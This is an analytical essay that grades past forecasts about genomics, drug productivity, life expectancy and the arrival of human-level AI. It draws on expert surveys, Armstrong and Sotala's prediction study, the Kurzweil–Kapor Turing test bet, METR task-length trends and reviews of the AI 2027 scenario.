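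Even after approval, a treatment may reach few patients at first. Casgevy launched in the United States at $2.2 million per patient and requires chemotherapy, so few people got it in its first year. Genetic testing has been slow to spread because there are too few people to explain the results. A specialist told GEN in 2021 that the United States had fewer than 5,000 genetic counsellors and about a quarter as many medical geneticists. She also cited evidence that surgeons were misreading tests, and that a significant number of women had both breasts removed after a test found a gene variant not known to be dangerous.

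Evans and colleagues also made forecasts, which have held up better than Collins's. They expected early benefits from diagnosing diseases caused by a single gene and from matching a few carefully chosen drugs to patients' genes, with new treatments for common diseases taking much longer. The Jackson Laboratory's *Genomic medicine into the 2020s and beyond* similarly places most of the initial effect in rare diseases and in cancers with known genetic causes. Evans and colleagues had ten more years of evidence than Collins, so the comparison isn't quite fair to him.

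### Did biotechnology produce more drugs?

Consultants and governments had also expected biotechnology to make drug companies more productive. In 2004 the innovation researchers Paul Nightingale and Paul Martin found that the industry's output had not kept up with its research spending. They called the biotech revolution a myth and argued that the technology was spreading slowly and in small steps, as earlier ones had. Nightingale, Martin, Michael Hopkins and others reached the same conclusion in a longer study in 2007. New tools could produce far more potential drug targets, but companies still had to find out which ones mattered in patients.

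Jack Scannell and colleagues calculated in 2012 that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. Sequencing and computing became far cheaper during those decades, so cheaper tools alone were not enough to make drug development cheaper. The researchers attributed the decline to stricter regulation, the difficulty of improving on good existing drugs, and too much faith in laboratory screening.

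The US Food and Drug Administration approved about 24 new drugs a year in 2000–2009 and about 46 a year in 2015–2024. Research spending also rose, so the number of new drugs per dollar improved much less, but its long decline seems to have stopped around 2010. This is probably partly due to genetics. A 2024 study found that drug programmes supported by genetic evidence were 2.6 times as likely to succeed as those without it.

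Nightingale, Martin and Hopkins were right about the promises of the 1990s, and the slow spread they expected fits what came later. Biotechnology did eventually raise output, so a reader who took "myth" to mean that it never would have been wrong. Counting approvals is a crude test, because a cure and a slightly better blood-pressure pill each count as one drug.

### How long people live

Kurzweil expected the same advances to lengthen lives. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was already rising by almost half a year every year, and that it would be rising by "more than a year every year within ten years". At that pace, a person's remaining life expectancy would increase as they aged.

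Luu found that Kurzweil's starting figure was also wrong. American life expectancy was rising by about 0.2 years per year, and the world average by about 0.3, mostly because poorer countries were catching up. Kurzweil later explained that he meant the years a person has left, not life expectancy at birth. The forecast was still wrong by that measure, because Americans aged 65 gained only a little over 0.1 years per year in the following decade. By 2016 he had moved the date to 2029, a delay of 18 years over a 15-year period.

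The demographers Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel made a much more careful forecast in 2002. They tracked the highest female life expectancy in any country for each year since 1840. This record had risen in an almost straight line, by about 0.24 years annually, from 45 years in Sweden to nearly 85 in Japan. They saw no sign of a limit and expected the record to reach 100 in about six decades. They also listed limits that earlier experts had proposed, and found that life expectancy had passed these limits an average of five years after publication.

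S. Jay Olshansky, who studies ageing and public health, had proposed one of these limits. In 1990 he and two colleagues argued that average life expectancy for men and women together was unlikely to pass 85 unless scientists learned to slow ageing itself. They reasoned that once few people die young, further gains have to come from the old, and even large falls in their death rates add little to the average. Saving a newborn adds about 80 years of life, while saving an 85-year-old adds perhaps six.

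The table compares the three forecasts with figures for 2019, the last year before the pandemic.

| Forecast | What it implied | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 2001 | Gains of more than a year per year from about 2011 | US life expectancy barely rose from 2011 to 2019 |
| Oeppen and Vaupel, 2002 | A record of about 89.2 years for women in 2019 | About 88, in Hong Kong |
| Olshansky and colleagues, 1990 | No more than 85 for both sexes together | 84.4 in Japan, just over 85 in Hong Kong |

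Kurzweil was far off. Oeppen and Vaupel were off by about a year over 19 years, much closer than a forecast of no change would have been. But record life expectancy rose by only about 0.18 years per year, three-quarters of the pace they expected. Olshansky's limit of 85 could hardly have been broken before the 2010s, since Japan's average was 78.9 in 1990. At Oeppen and Vaupel's historical pace, Japan would have passed 85 around 2016, but it still hadn't by 2024. The slowdown supports Olshansky's reasoning, though Hong Kong's figure suggests that 85 is not a firm ceiling.

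The best-known evidence for the slowdown comes from a 2024 study by Olshansky and his colleagues of Hong Kong, the United States and eight countries with very long-lived populations from 1990 to 2019. They found that gains in life expectancy had slowed in nearly all of them, and concluded that radical life extension is implausible this century without a way to slow ageing. Anyone can check the figures against public death records, but Olshansky has defended a limit to life expectancy since 1990, and he and his colleagues chose the test by defining "radical" as a gain of 0.3 years per year. Oeppen and Vaupel's trend is slower than that, so ruling out 0.3 does not refute it.

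Vaupel disagreed until his death in 2022. In a 2021 article, he and two colleagues argued that record life expectancy was still rising, though they admitted that forecasts were very uncertain. More independent support for a slowdown came in 2025, when José Andrade and two other demographers forecast the lifespans of people born between 1939 and 2000 in 23 rich countries. Using several methods, they found that none of these generations was likely to live to 100 on average.

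Genomics has had little effect on lifespan so far. The physician Michael Joyner and the epidemiologist Nigel Paneth, quoted in Cambridge MedChem Consulting's *Promises, promises, and precision medicine*, saw no effect of the genome project on life expectancy by 2019. Life expectancy is a fair test of Kurzweil's claim, but a harsh one for medicines that treat rare diseases. Ordinary prevention did much more. *Will Precision Medicine Lead to a Healthier Population?* (Cooper and Paneth, 2020) reports that US cancer death rates fell by over 30% in 25 years, and that lower tobacco use accounts for 40–50% of the decline among men.

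## Predictions of when human-level AI would arrive

There is no agreed measure of human-level AI. Some forecasters of the 1990s and 2000s meant a machine that could pass for a person in conversation, while others meant one that could outthink everyone at almost everything. Many of the dates they predicted fall between 2020 and 2035, so those predictions are only now becoming possible to check.

### The forecasts and their reasons

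In one of the best-known predictions, presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium, the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, largely because computing power had grown so steadily (*The Coming Technological Singularity*, 1993). The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been saying this for thirty years, so Vinge added fixed dates: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030."

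Vinge's thirty-year deadline passed in March 2023 without superhuman intelligence, so a strict grader would mark that version of his prediction wrong. His range of dates stays open until the end of 2030. Vinge also wrote that if he was wrong, he would expect hardware performance to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design of such complicated chips. Clock speeds did level off at about that time, but the cause was heat, and total computing power kept growing.

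In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Hans Moravec recalls how his predictions changed. In 1974 he thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could build a computer as powerful as the brain in about ten years. By the end of the 1970s he expected it to take 20 years, with funding like that of weapons laboratories. In the mid-1980s he stopped counting on special funding and extrapolated the falling price of computing, which gave a date of 2020 to 2030. In the 1990s he raised his estimate of the brain's power tenfold, but the price of computing was also falling faster, so the date stayed at about 2030.

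Moravec's date therefore slipped from 1984 to about 2030 in his first decade or so of forecasting and then hardly moved. The first two dates depended on money that nobody spent, so counting them as misses would be harsh. All of these dates are for hardware. *Mind Children* also predicts human equivalence in 40 years (2028), and readers disagree about whether that refers to the hardware or to a machine that thinks. A decade later, in *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec expected robot brains to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050.

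The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar argument in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), which outlined "the case for believing" that superhuman AI would arrive in the first third of this century. He put the brain's speed between $10^{14}$ operations per second, Moravec's figure, and $10^{17}$. He expected the best supercomputers to pass the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024. Both hardware forecasts were right. IBM's Blue Gene/L passed the lower figure by 2005, and China's Sunway TaihuLight passed the higher one, in peak speed, in 2016.

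In 2008 Bostrom added a note saying that he had outlined a case, not made a prediction, and that he gave superintelligence less than a 50% chance of arriving by 2033. If it does arrive by then, people will probably credit him with a correct forecast, even though he thought it probably wouldn't.

Kurzweil has consistently said that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. His 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* also predicts a "Singularity" in 2045, when the machine intelligence created in a year will be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. In *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI timelines, finds no clear reason why the decisive change should come at a billion rather than in the early 2030s, when Kurzweil already expects astonishing machines. The group also points out that he uses the amount of new hardware produced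 each year where he should use the total stock. Kurzweil arrived at 2045 by choosing a large number on a curve, so it is hard to say what event would confirm the prediction.

Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, gave the most precise forecast. For ten years he had expected roughly human-level AI in 2025, and in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009) he put numbers on his uncertainty.

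| Forecaster | Event | Dates given | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | Within 30 years; between 2005 and 2030 | First date passed, range open |
| Moravec, 1988 | Human equivalence | 2028 | Open |
| Moravec, about 1999 | Robots start to rival human intelligence | By 2050 | Open |
| Bostrom, 1998 and 2008 | Superintelligence | By 2033, with a chance below 50% | Open |
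| Kurzweil, 1999 and 2005 | Turing test; Singularity | 2029; 2045 | Open |
| Legg, 2009 | Roughly human-level AI | Most likely 2025, mean 2028, 90% range 2018–2036 | Most likely year passed, range open |

Legg later said that his forecast followed a log-normal curve, which has a long tail of late dates. A log-normal curve with his mode and mean, starting at the end of 2009, puts about half of its probability before the end of 2026 and more than 99% before 2050. In a 2011 interview, however, he gave only a 90% chance by 2050. That estimate agrees with the curve about the most likely dates but makes a delay past 2050 more than ten times as likely. Carl Shulman, one of his readers, had objected in 2009 that such a narrow range needed a good explanation of why equally well-informed people disagreed.

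None of the events in the table has clearly happened. Bostrom's criterion was a machine much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills and general wisdom. The criterion in a later survey was a machine that could work in most human professions as well as a typical person, and no robot can yet replace most nurses or plumbers. Someone who counts only intellectual work could argue that human-level AI is already here. Legg predicted that sceptics would deny that human-level AI had arrived when it did. He is probably right, but such disagreement makes his forecast harder to grade.

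Sceptics seldom gave dates, and those who did often chose dates too distant for anyone now alive to check. Armstrong predicted in 2007 that AI would arrive in 2207, but he writes in his *AI timeline prediction data* that he no longer stands by this. A sceptical forecast can still be proved wrong long before its date. After a computer won at chess in 1997, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told *The New York Times* that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat people at the board game Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players in 2016, about 81 years earlier than Hut had suggested.

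### What the early surveys asked, and whom

Surveys should be less likely than published predictions to over-represent people with something exciting to say, but the early ones were small and most took place at meetings about advanced AI. The table shows median answers from AI Impacts' *A summary of AI surveys* and related pages. Respondents in the 1972 survey were asked for a date instead of probabilities.

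| Survey | People | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michie, 1972 | 67 | – | 2022 | – |
| AGI-09 conference, 2009 | 21 | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Oxford conference, 2011 | 35 | 2028 | 2050 | 2150 |
| Kruel interviews, 2011–12 | 37 | 2025 | 2035 | 2070 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

In 2006 a conference at Dartmouth College marked 50 years since the meeting that launched AI. In an informal poll there, 41% of respondents said computers would take more than 50 years to "simulate every aspect of human intelligence" and 41% said they never would, according to AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey*. The question's wording echoes the original 1956 proposal, which *The Dartmouth College Artificial Intelligence Conference* (Moor, 2006) quotes. The poll is weak evidence of the field's view, because nobody knows how many people answered and many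 of them were probably students. "Every aspect" could also include consciousness, and someone can expect machines to do every job without expecting them to be conscious.

The 2009 survey has the opposite bias, because few people go to a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI) if they think it is impossible. Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011) questioned 21 attendees for *How long until human-level AI?*, and 17 of them were actively doing AI research, according to h+ Magazine (2010). The dates in the table are for passing a Turing test. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* reports that the answers moved by only a few years when participants imagined $100 billion of extra funding (or $1 billion, on some forms with a typing error). Companies have since spent several times $100 billion on chips and data centres for AI.

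Sandberg and Bostrom's *Machine Intelligence Survey* (2011) polled attendees at an Oxford conference on the effects of machine intelligence. Only 41% of those present replied, and fewer than half of these had a relevant technical background. Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that such a small, self-selected group proved nothing in particular. They also asked how likely IBM's Watson was to win the quiz show Jeopardy! a few weeks later. The median answer was 64.5%, and Watson won.

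Three of the surveys' dates for a 10% chance of human-level AI have passed. That isn't evidence against the surveys, because an event with a 10% chance of happening by a given date usually doesn't. The median date from Donald Michie's 1972 survey has passed too, but AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* notes that his form apparently offered no option between 20 and 50 years.

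### Armstrong and Sotala's list

The claim that AI is always 20 years away comes mostly from one study, *How We’re Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), which analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. The predictions came from a literature search that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter did for the Singularity Institute, a group concerned about the risks of advanced AI. They found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, including these 95.

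Armstrong first reduced each prediction to a single year. He took the middle of a range, the year given a 50% chance, or the median prediction from a group of experts. If someone predicted only AI that was weaker or stronger than human-level, he used that date unchanged. Some statements required judgment because "within thirty years" can mean a range or a deadline.

Of the 62 predictions labelled as expert, 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the other 33 (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expert predictions were indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and from past failed ones. They found little support for the idea that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

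Katja Grace of AI Impacts later found that the comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a misread spreadsheet. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the column labelled "expert authority" marked predictions that relied on expert intuition instead of a model or an argument. It did not record whether the person making the prediction was an expert, so Kurzweil, Moravec and three others appeared on both sides of the comparison. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, confirmed the mistake and noted that Grace could find it only because he and Armstrong had published their data. By then Armstrong and colleagues had repeated the claim based on this comparison in their 2014 paper.

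Armstrong regrouped the predictions by the forecaster's actual field and found that 54% of AGI researchers' predictions were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for people who were neither researchers nor futurists. For its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey results and other doubtful entries and added some missing predictions, ending up with 65. Among those made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. Nobody can yet say which group is more accurate.

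The comparison with failed predictions has a different flaw. Short predictions fail first, so the failed ones should be shorter on average than the whole list, even if forecasters never change their habits. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person predicts AI in 10 years, one in 20 and one in 30. By 2005, two 10-year predictions and one 20-year prediction have failed. These three average about 13 years, while all nine average 20. If the failed predictions look the same as the whole list, as Armstrong and Sotala found, the later predictions must differ from the earlier ones.

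AI Impacts also compared predictions made before and after 2000 and found that both groups placed human-level AI a very similar number of years ahead, apart from six optimistic predictions made before 1980. This similarity counts against the forecasters only if they should have learned something in the meantime. Someone who sees a constant 4% chance each year will always say that there is an even chance within about 17 years, and won't be making a mistake by repeating that estimate later.

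### What disagreement proves

Predicted dates for human-level AI are decades apart, so many of them will be wrong whenever it arrives. In AI Impacts' list, the median date in predictions made since 2000 is 2042. If human-level AI arrives in 2030, at least half of those predictions will have been 12 or more years too late. If it arrives in 2055, at least half will have been 13 or more years too early.

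When experts disagree, we can't tell from the disagreement alone which of them are wrong. Armstrong and Sotala argue that if experts with the same training reach opposite conclusions, those conclusions can't come from their expertise, so we should discount them. This goes too far, because a minority can know something the others have overlooked. Some engineers, for example, expected clock speeds to stall while the industry's roadmap projected a steep rise. Disagreement is a good reason for a wider range of dates, as Shulman told Legg, and a wider range includes earlier dates as well as later ones.

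### Chess, speech, translation, driving and conversation

Forecasters often treated narrower abilities as steps towards human-level AI. Machines have achieved an easy version of most of these abilities, but some people had a harder version in mind.

| Ability | Easier version | Harder version |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beat the world champion in a match: 1997 | – |
| Speech recognition | Match professional transcribers on recorded phone calls: 2016 | Replace the keyboard: no |
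| Translation | Match human translators on single sentences of Chinese news: 2018 | Match them on long texts in any language: not yet |
| Driving | Carry the public without a driver in one area: 2020 | Drive wherever a person can: not yet |
| Conversation | Pass as human for five minutes: 2025 | Pass the test in Kurzweil's bet: open |

Chess is the only ability in the table with an undisputed date. Microsoft announced the speech and translation results, and both depended on the choice of test. Other researchers soon showed that people still preferred human translations when they read whole documents instead of separate sentences.

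Alan Turing predicted in 1950 that by about 2000 a computer would fool an average questioner 30% of the time after five minutes. In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, fooled 33% of the judges at an event in London. Taken literally, Turing's forecast came true 14 years late. But the judges could attribute most of the program's failures to the boy's age and poor English.

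Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, ran a much better test in 2025. Each judge chatted with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then said which was the person. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was told to play a particular kind of young person, the judges picked it as the human 73% of the time. A machine that nobody could tell from a person would get 50%, so GPT-4.5 seemed more human than the actual people. Without those instructions it got 36%, and ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, got 23%.

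### The bet between Kurzweil and Kapor

In *Bet 1*, Kapor and Kurzweil (2002) staked $20,000 on whether any machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. Kapor bet that none would, because he doubted that a machine without a body or human experience could imitate someone who had both. The money goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, if Kapor wins, and to Kurzweil's own foundation if Kurzweil wins.

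Their test is far harder than Jones and Bergen's. *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) requires three judges to each interview one computer and three people by text, for two hours per candidate. The computer has to convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank has to equal or beat that of at least two of the people.

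Even a computer that imitated humans perfectly could easily fail. If the judges couldn't tell the candidates apart, ranked them at random, and called the lowest one the machine, the computer would pass both parts of a trial about 56% of the time. A session has at least three trials, but the rules don't specify how many the computer has to pass. With three trials, a perfect imitator would win 92% of the time if it had to pass only one, and 18% of the time if it had to pass all three. A committee of Kurzweil, Kapor and a third person, or their representatives, can settle this in its detailed rules, and the $20,000 may depend on its decision.

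The bet stays open until the end of 2029. Kurzweil could have tried to claim victory in 2014, but he rejected the claim that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he expected a long period of dubious claims. He was stricter here than in his reviews of his own books. In a September 2025 copy of Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), forecasters gave him an 85% chance of winning.

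Passing the Turing test would show less about intelligence than either man probably expected in 2002. To seem human, a machine has to hide how quickly it works and how much it knows. The Skeptic's *The Turing test is no longer fit for purpose* (2026) calls for a different benchmark.

### Old verdicts, read in 2026

In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala described AI as a machine that nobody knew how to build. They distinguished "grind", progress from money and hard work, from "insight", which needs new ideas and is much harder to predict. Progress since then has needed both. Companies spent far more on computing power and training, and researchers had to find better designs for neural networks. Even someone who foresaw the spending in 2012 would have had to guess when those designs would come.

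Armstrong and Sotala's advice to be much less certain about dates still seems right. The popular version of their finding, that predicting AI in about 20 years is laughable, has held up less well. A forecast made in 2005 that AI was 16 to 25 years away would put its arrival between 2021 and 2030.

Legg made a second forecast that graders would have marked differently in 2019, 2022 and 2026. In December 2011 he expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned rather than programmed. At the end of 2019 researchers had separate systems for each ability but no single system that combined them, so the forecast looked wrong. In 2022 DeepMind published Gato, one network that could play video games, describe pictures, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. It couldn't hear, but many readers thought it was close enough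 to count, which would make the forecast about three years late. By 2026 ordinary AI assistants could see, hear and talk far better than Gato, so Legg's forecast of "basic" abilities looks modest and seems to have come true a little late. Legg also helped to run the company that built Gato, so he had some control over the result.

Luu published his review of futurists in 2022, a few months before ChatGPT was released. His low score for Kurzweil still stands, because it covers predictions whose dates had already passed. But anyone who took it as a reason to ignore Kurzweil's date for the Turing test would have been surprised by how close machines came to passing within three years. Kurzweil's failed predictions were mostly about products and habits, and they turned out to be a poor guide to his Turing test forecast.

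The economist John Quiggin, who remains unconvinced, republished a sceptical review of Kurzweil's 2005 book in October as *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026), with the subtitle "Like fusion power, superhuman AI is 20 years away". The comparison suits a forecast whose date moves as time passes, as Moravec's did in the 1970s, but not those of Kurzweil, who has kept to 2029 since 1999, or Legg, who named 2025 in 1999 and still called it the most likely year in 2011. Both men gave dates specific enough to be proved wrong, and the next few years will show whether they were.

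### Right for the stated reason?

All five forecasters relied on the growth of computing power, and they were broadly right about it. Legg expected a supercomputer to reach $10^{18}$ operations per second by 2020, and one did in 2022. Moravec (1998) went further in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* and argued that AI improves as fast as researchers' computers do. He blamed the slow progress of the 1970s and 1980s on shrinking budgets, which had left researchers with computers no faster than those of the 1960s. His view has held up much better than that of his adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, who thought that existing computers were fast enough and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs.

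The scale of computation was roughly right too. At Bostrom's two estimates of the brain's speed, a machine would do between $6 \times 10^{22}$ and $6 \times 10^{25}$ operations in 20 years, about the time it takes to raise a person. OpenAI used about $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations to train GPT-3 in 2020, and outsiders estimate that it used around $2 \times 10^{25}$ for GPT-4, released in 2023. The match could be a coincidence, and neither model was human-level. But it suggests that comparing computers with brains was a better guide than it seemed in 2012, when Armstrong and Sotala complained that people making such forecasts often didn't address whether AI also needed new ideas.

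Most of the forecasters were wrong about how machines would learn. Bostrom expected researchers to copy the brain's learning rules, which he guessed they would know well enough by 2012. He doubted backpropagation, a method that adjusts each connection in a network according to its share of the error, because it "doesn't scale well" beyond a few thousand neurons. Engineers now use it to train networks with hundreds of billions of connections. Kurzweil also expected to win his bet by reverse-engineering the brain, but the chatbots that come closest to passing the Turing test learned mainly from text that people had written. A strong majority at the 2009 AGI conference expected more from designs that combined many techniques than from any single technique.

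Legg came closest. In 2009 he wrote that computing power would soon stop being the main obstacle and that progress would depend on finding the right algorithms. He pointed to graphics cards, which were already speeding up the training of deep neural networks about a hundredfold, and to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. He guessed that within ten years researchers would have powerful models that learned to represent the world in layers. Graphics cards, reinforcement learning and layered models all became central to modern AI. The specific models he listed as promising, including deep belief networks, liquid computation and slow feature analysis, are now mostly of historical interest. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was not introduced until 2017.

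## How much weight the record gives to current AI timeline claims

Legg was unusual in 2009 for giving a range of dates with probabilities. Many forecasters of advanced AI now do the same, and some publish new numbers every few months, so Kurzweil's hit rate is a poor guide to their accuracy. Readers can learn more by comparing each current claim with the older forecasts it most resembles, and by checking how forecasts made since 2015 have done so far.

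### Computing power and task length

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, known as "biological anchors", refined the brain comparisons of Moravec and Bostrom. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her estimates ranged from roughly the computation a human brain performs from birth to adulthood, about $10^{24}$ operations, to the computation all nervous systems performed over evolution, about $10^{41}$. She gave each estimate a weight, then worked out when someone could afford that much computation as chips got cheaper, algorithms improved and budgets grew.

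Cotra's median date was about 2050, and two years later she moved it to about 2040. Moravec's date depended on a single estimate of the brain's computing power, whereas Cotra's range covers 17 powers of ten, so one bad estimate can't ruin her forecast. But because the range is so wide, her date depends heavily on the weights, which she chose by judgment.

METR, a research group that tests AI models, extrapolates from the length of the tasks that models can complete. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), its researchers timed skilled people on software and research tasks, then found the task length at which each model succeeds half the time. This was about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models in early 2025. The figure for the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and later measurements gave a doubling time of about four months.

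These two rates give forecasts about two years apart. From 50 minutes in February 2025, it takes about 7.6 doublings to reach a task that takes a person a working month. That happens in August 2029 if task length doubles every seven months, and in September 2027 if it doubles every four. As with memory prices, much of the error in such forecasts comes from misjudging the rate.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under different assumptions about how long people take to do the tasks. The task lengths could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but with a doubling every four months, that amounts to only five months of progress.

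A larger problem is that tasks at work differ from tasks in a test. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the extrapolations with data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own research. At an 80% success rate, the task lengths Naam estimated from models' benchmark scores were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. If real work follows the same trend from a lower starting point, a 33-fold gap means a delay of about 20 months. But Naam found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the trend implied. If that continues, the delay will get longer every month. He acknowledges the objection that Anthropic, which has released less data, may be far ahead of both.

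The comparison with memory prices also fails because memory prices matter to buyers directly, while forecasters have to convert task length into an event such as the automation of all coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), who had used task length in their own forecasts, concede in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what length would be enough, or whether any finite length would be.

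### Surveys of AI researchers

The worst fault of the early surveys was that they mostly polled people at meetings about advanced AI. Katja Grace and colleagues corrected this by writing to researchers who had published at leading conferences, and got 352 replies in 2016 and 2,778 in 2023. The combined forecast in 2016 was a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. That date was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey.

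Respondents to the 2023 survey also estimated when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, and the date for an even chance was 2116. Machines that can do every task can do every job, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks, but it is 69 years later. Because the wording changed the answer so much, neither year deserves much weight by itself.

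The 2016 survey also asked about narrower milestones, and a few of these can now be graded:

| Milestone | Median date | What happened | Timing error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | Robots could not do it by then | Late |
| Write simple Python programs, such as a sorting routine | 2024 | About 2021 | −3 years |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 2026 | About 2023 | −3 years |
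| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | 2025 | −25 years |

A model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam problems, on which the best human entrant scored 90. As on the Foresight Exchange, the long-dated forecasts that settle first are those where the event came early, which makes the researchers look more pessimistic than they were. Still, an error of 25 years on a 34-year horizon is very large.

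### A forecasting tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament for 169 people. Some were experts on the questions' subjects, and others were *superforecasters*, people with unusually accurate records on earlier questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 of the 172 questions to be settled. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome of four AI questions.

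| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, and the superforecasters did worse. Because the forecasts are probabilities, a reader can calculate how far to shift trust from one group to the other. The experts gave the Olympiad result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying the ratios for all four questions gives about 65, so someone who trusted the groups equally in 2022 would now favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four outcomes depended on the same rapid progress in language models. If they are counted as a single surprise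 of average size, the ratio falls to about 3 to 1.

Even that shift applies only to AI. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither group's individual forecasters beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Both groups were far too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

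The correlations between forecasters' accuracy on the short-range questions and their views of the long-range risks were all close to zero, so we can't yet use accuracy over three years to judge whom to believe about 2050. A better test comes in 2030, the due date for a forecasting question on whether Nick Bostrom will affirm that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

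### AI 2027

Kurzweil's stories of the future and "The Long Boom" were a decade or more old before their authors reviewed them. The AI Futures Project began grading its scenario, AI 2027, within a year of publishing it in April 2025. AI 2027 follows a fictional company that automates coding and then AI research, and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. Its authors described this timeline as faster than their median forecasts.

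AI 2027's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote an earlier scenario in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls it "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the last four years". Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, also worked on AI 2027, so he isn't a neutral judge. The 2021 scenario mostly extended existing trends, but the second half of AI 2027 depends on AI speeding up its own development.

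The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Averaging all 15 predictions gives 75%, but Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average by category because seven of the predictions are about computing power. At 65%, the rise to superintelligence that the scenario places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. In July they raised their estimate to about 75%, which by the same arithmetic gives August 2027 to the end of 2028.

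*Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review from autumn 2025, judged that events were only about a month behind the scenario. These verdicts are closer than they look, because if a forecast made in April for the end of August comes true at the end of September, it has taken six months instead of five, so events moved at 83% of the expected pace.

The averages combine very different results. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue slightly beat the forecast, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. Task lengths grew at either 66% or 104% of the expected pace, depending on whether the comparison uses the published graph, which contained an error, or the path that the scenario's model actually implied.

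The rest of the scenario depends most on how much AI speeds up software research, and in February this looked far behind. Second Thoughts, a newsletter, calculated that the speed-up was only 17% of what had been predicted. The AI Futures Project replied that this was arguably too harsh, because it had lowered its estimates of both the starting point and later progress after a METR experiment found that early-2025 tools slowed experienced programmers down. By November, using new evidence from inside Anthropic, the project judged AI's contribution to be five months ahead of the scenario. Because the assessment changed so much in nine months, it should carry little weight.

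### Company leaders

Heads of AI companies are insiders like Bill Gates, and they know about models that the public hasn't seen. But like Francis Collins, they need money, and they partly control whether their forecasts come true. Elon Musk has a poor record. In 2016 he expected a Tesla to drive itself across the United States by the end of 2017, and in 2020 he said AI would be vastly smarter than people in less than five years, but neither happened on time.

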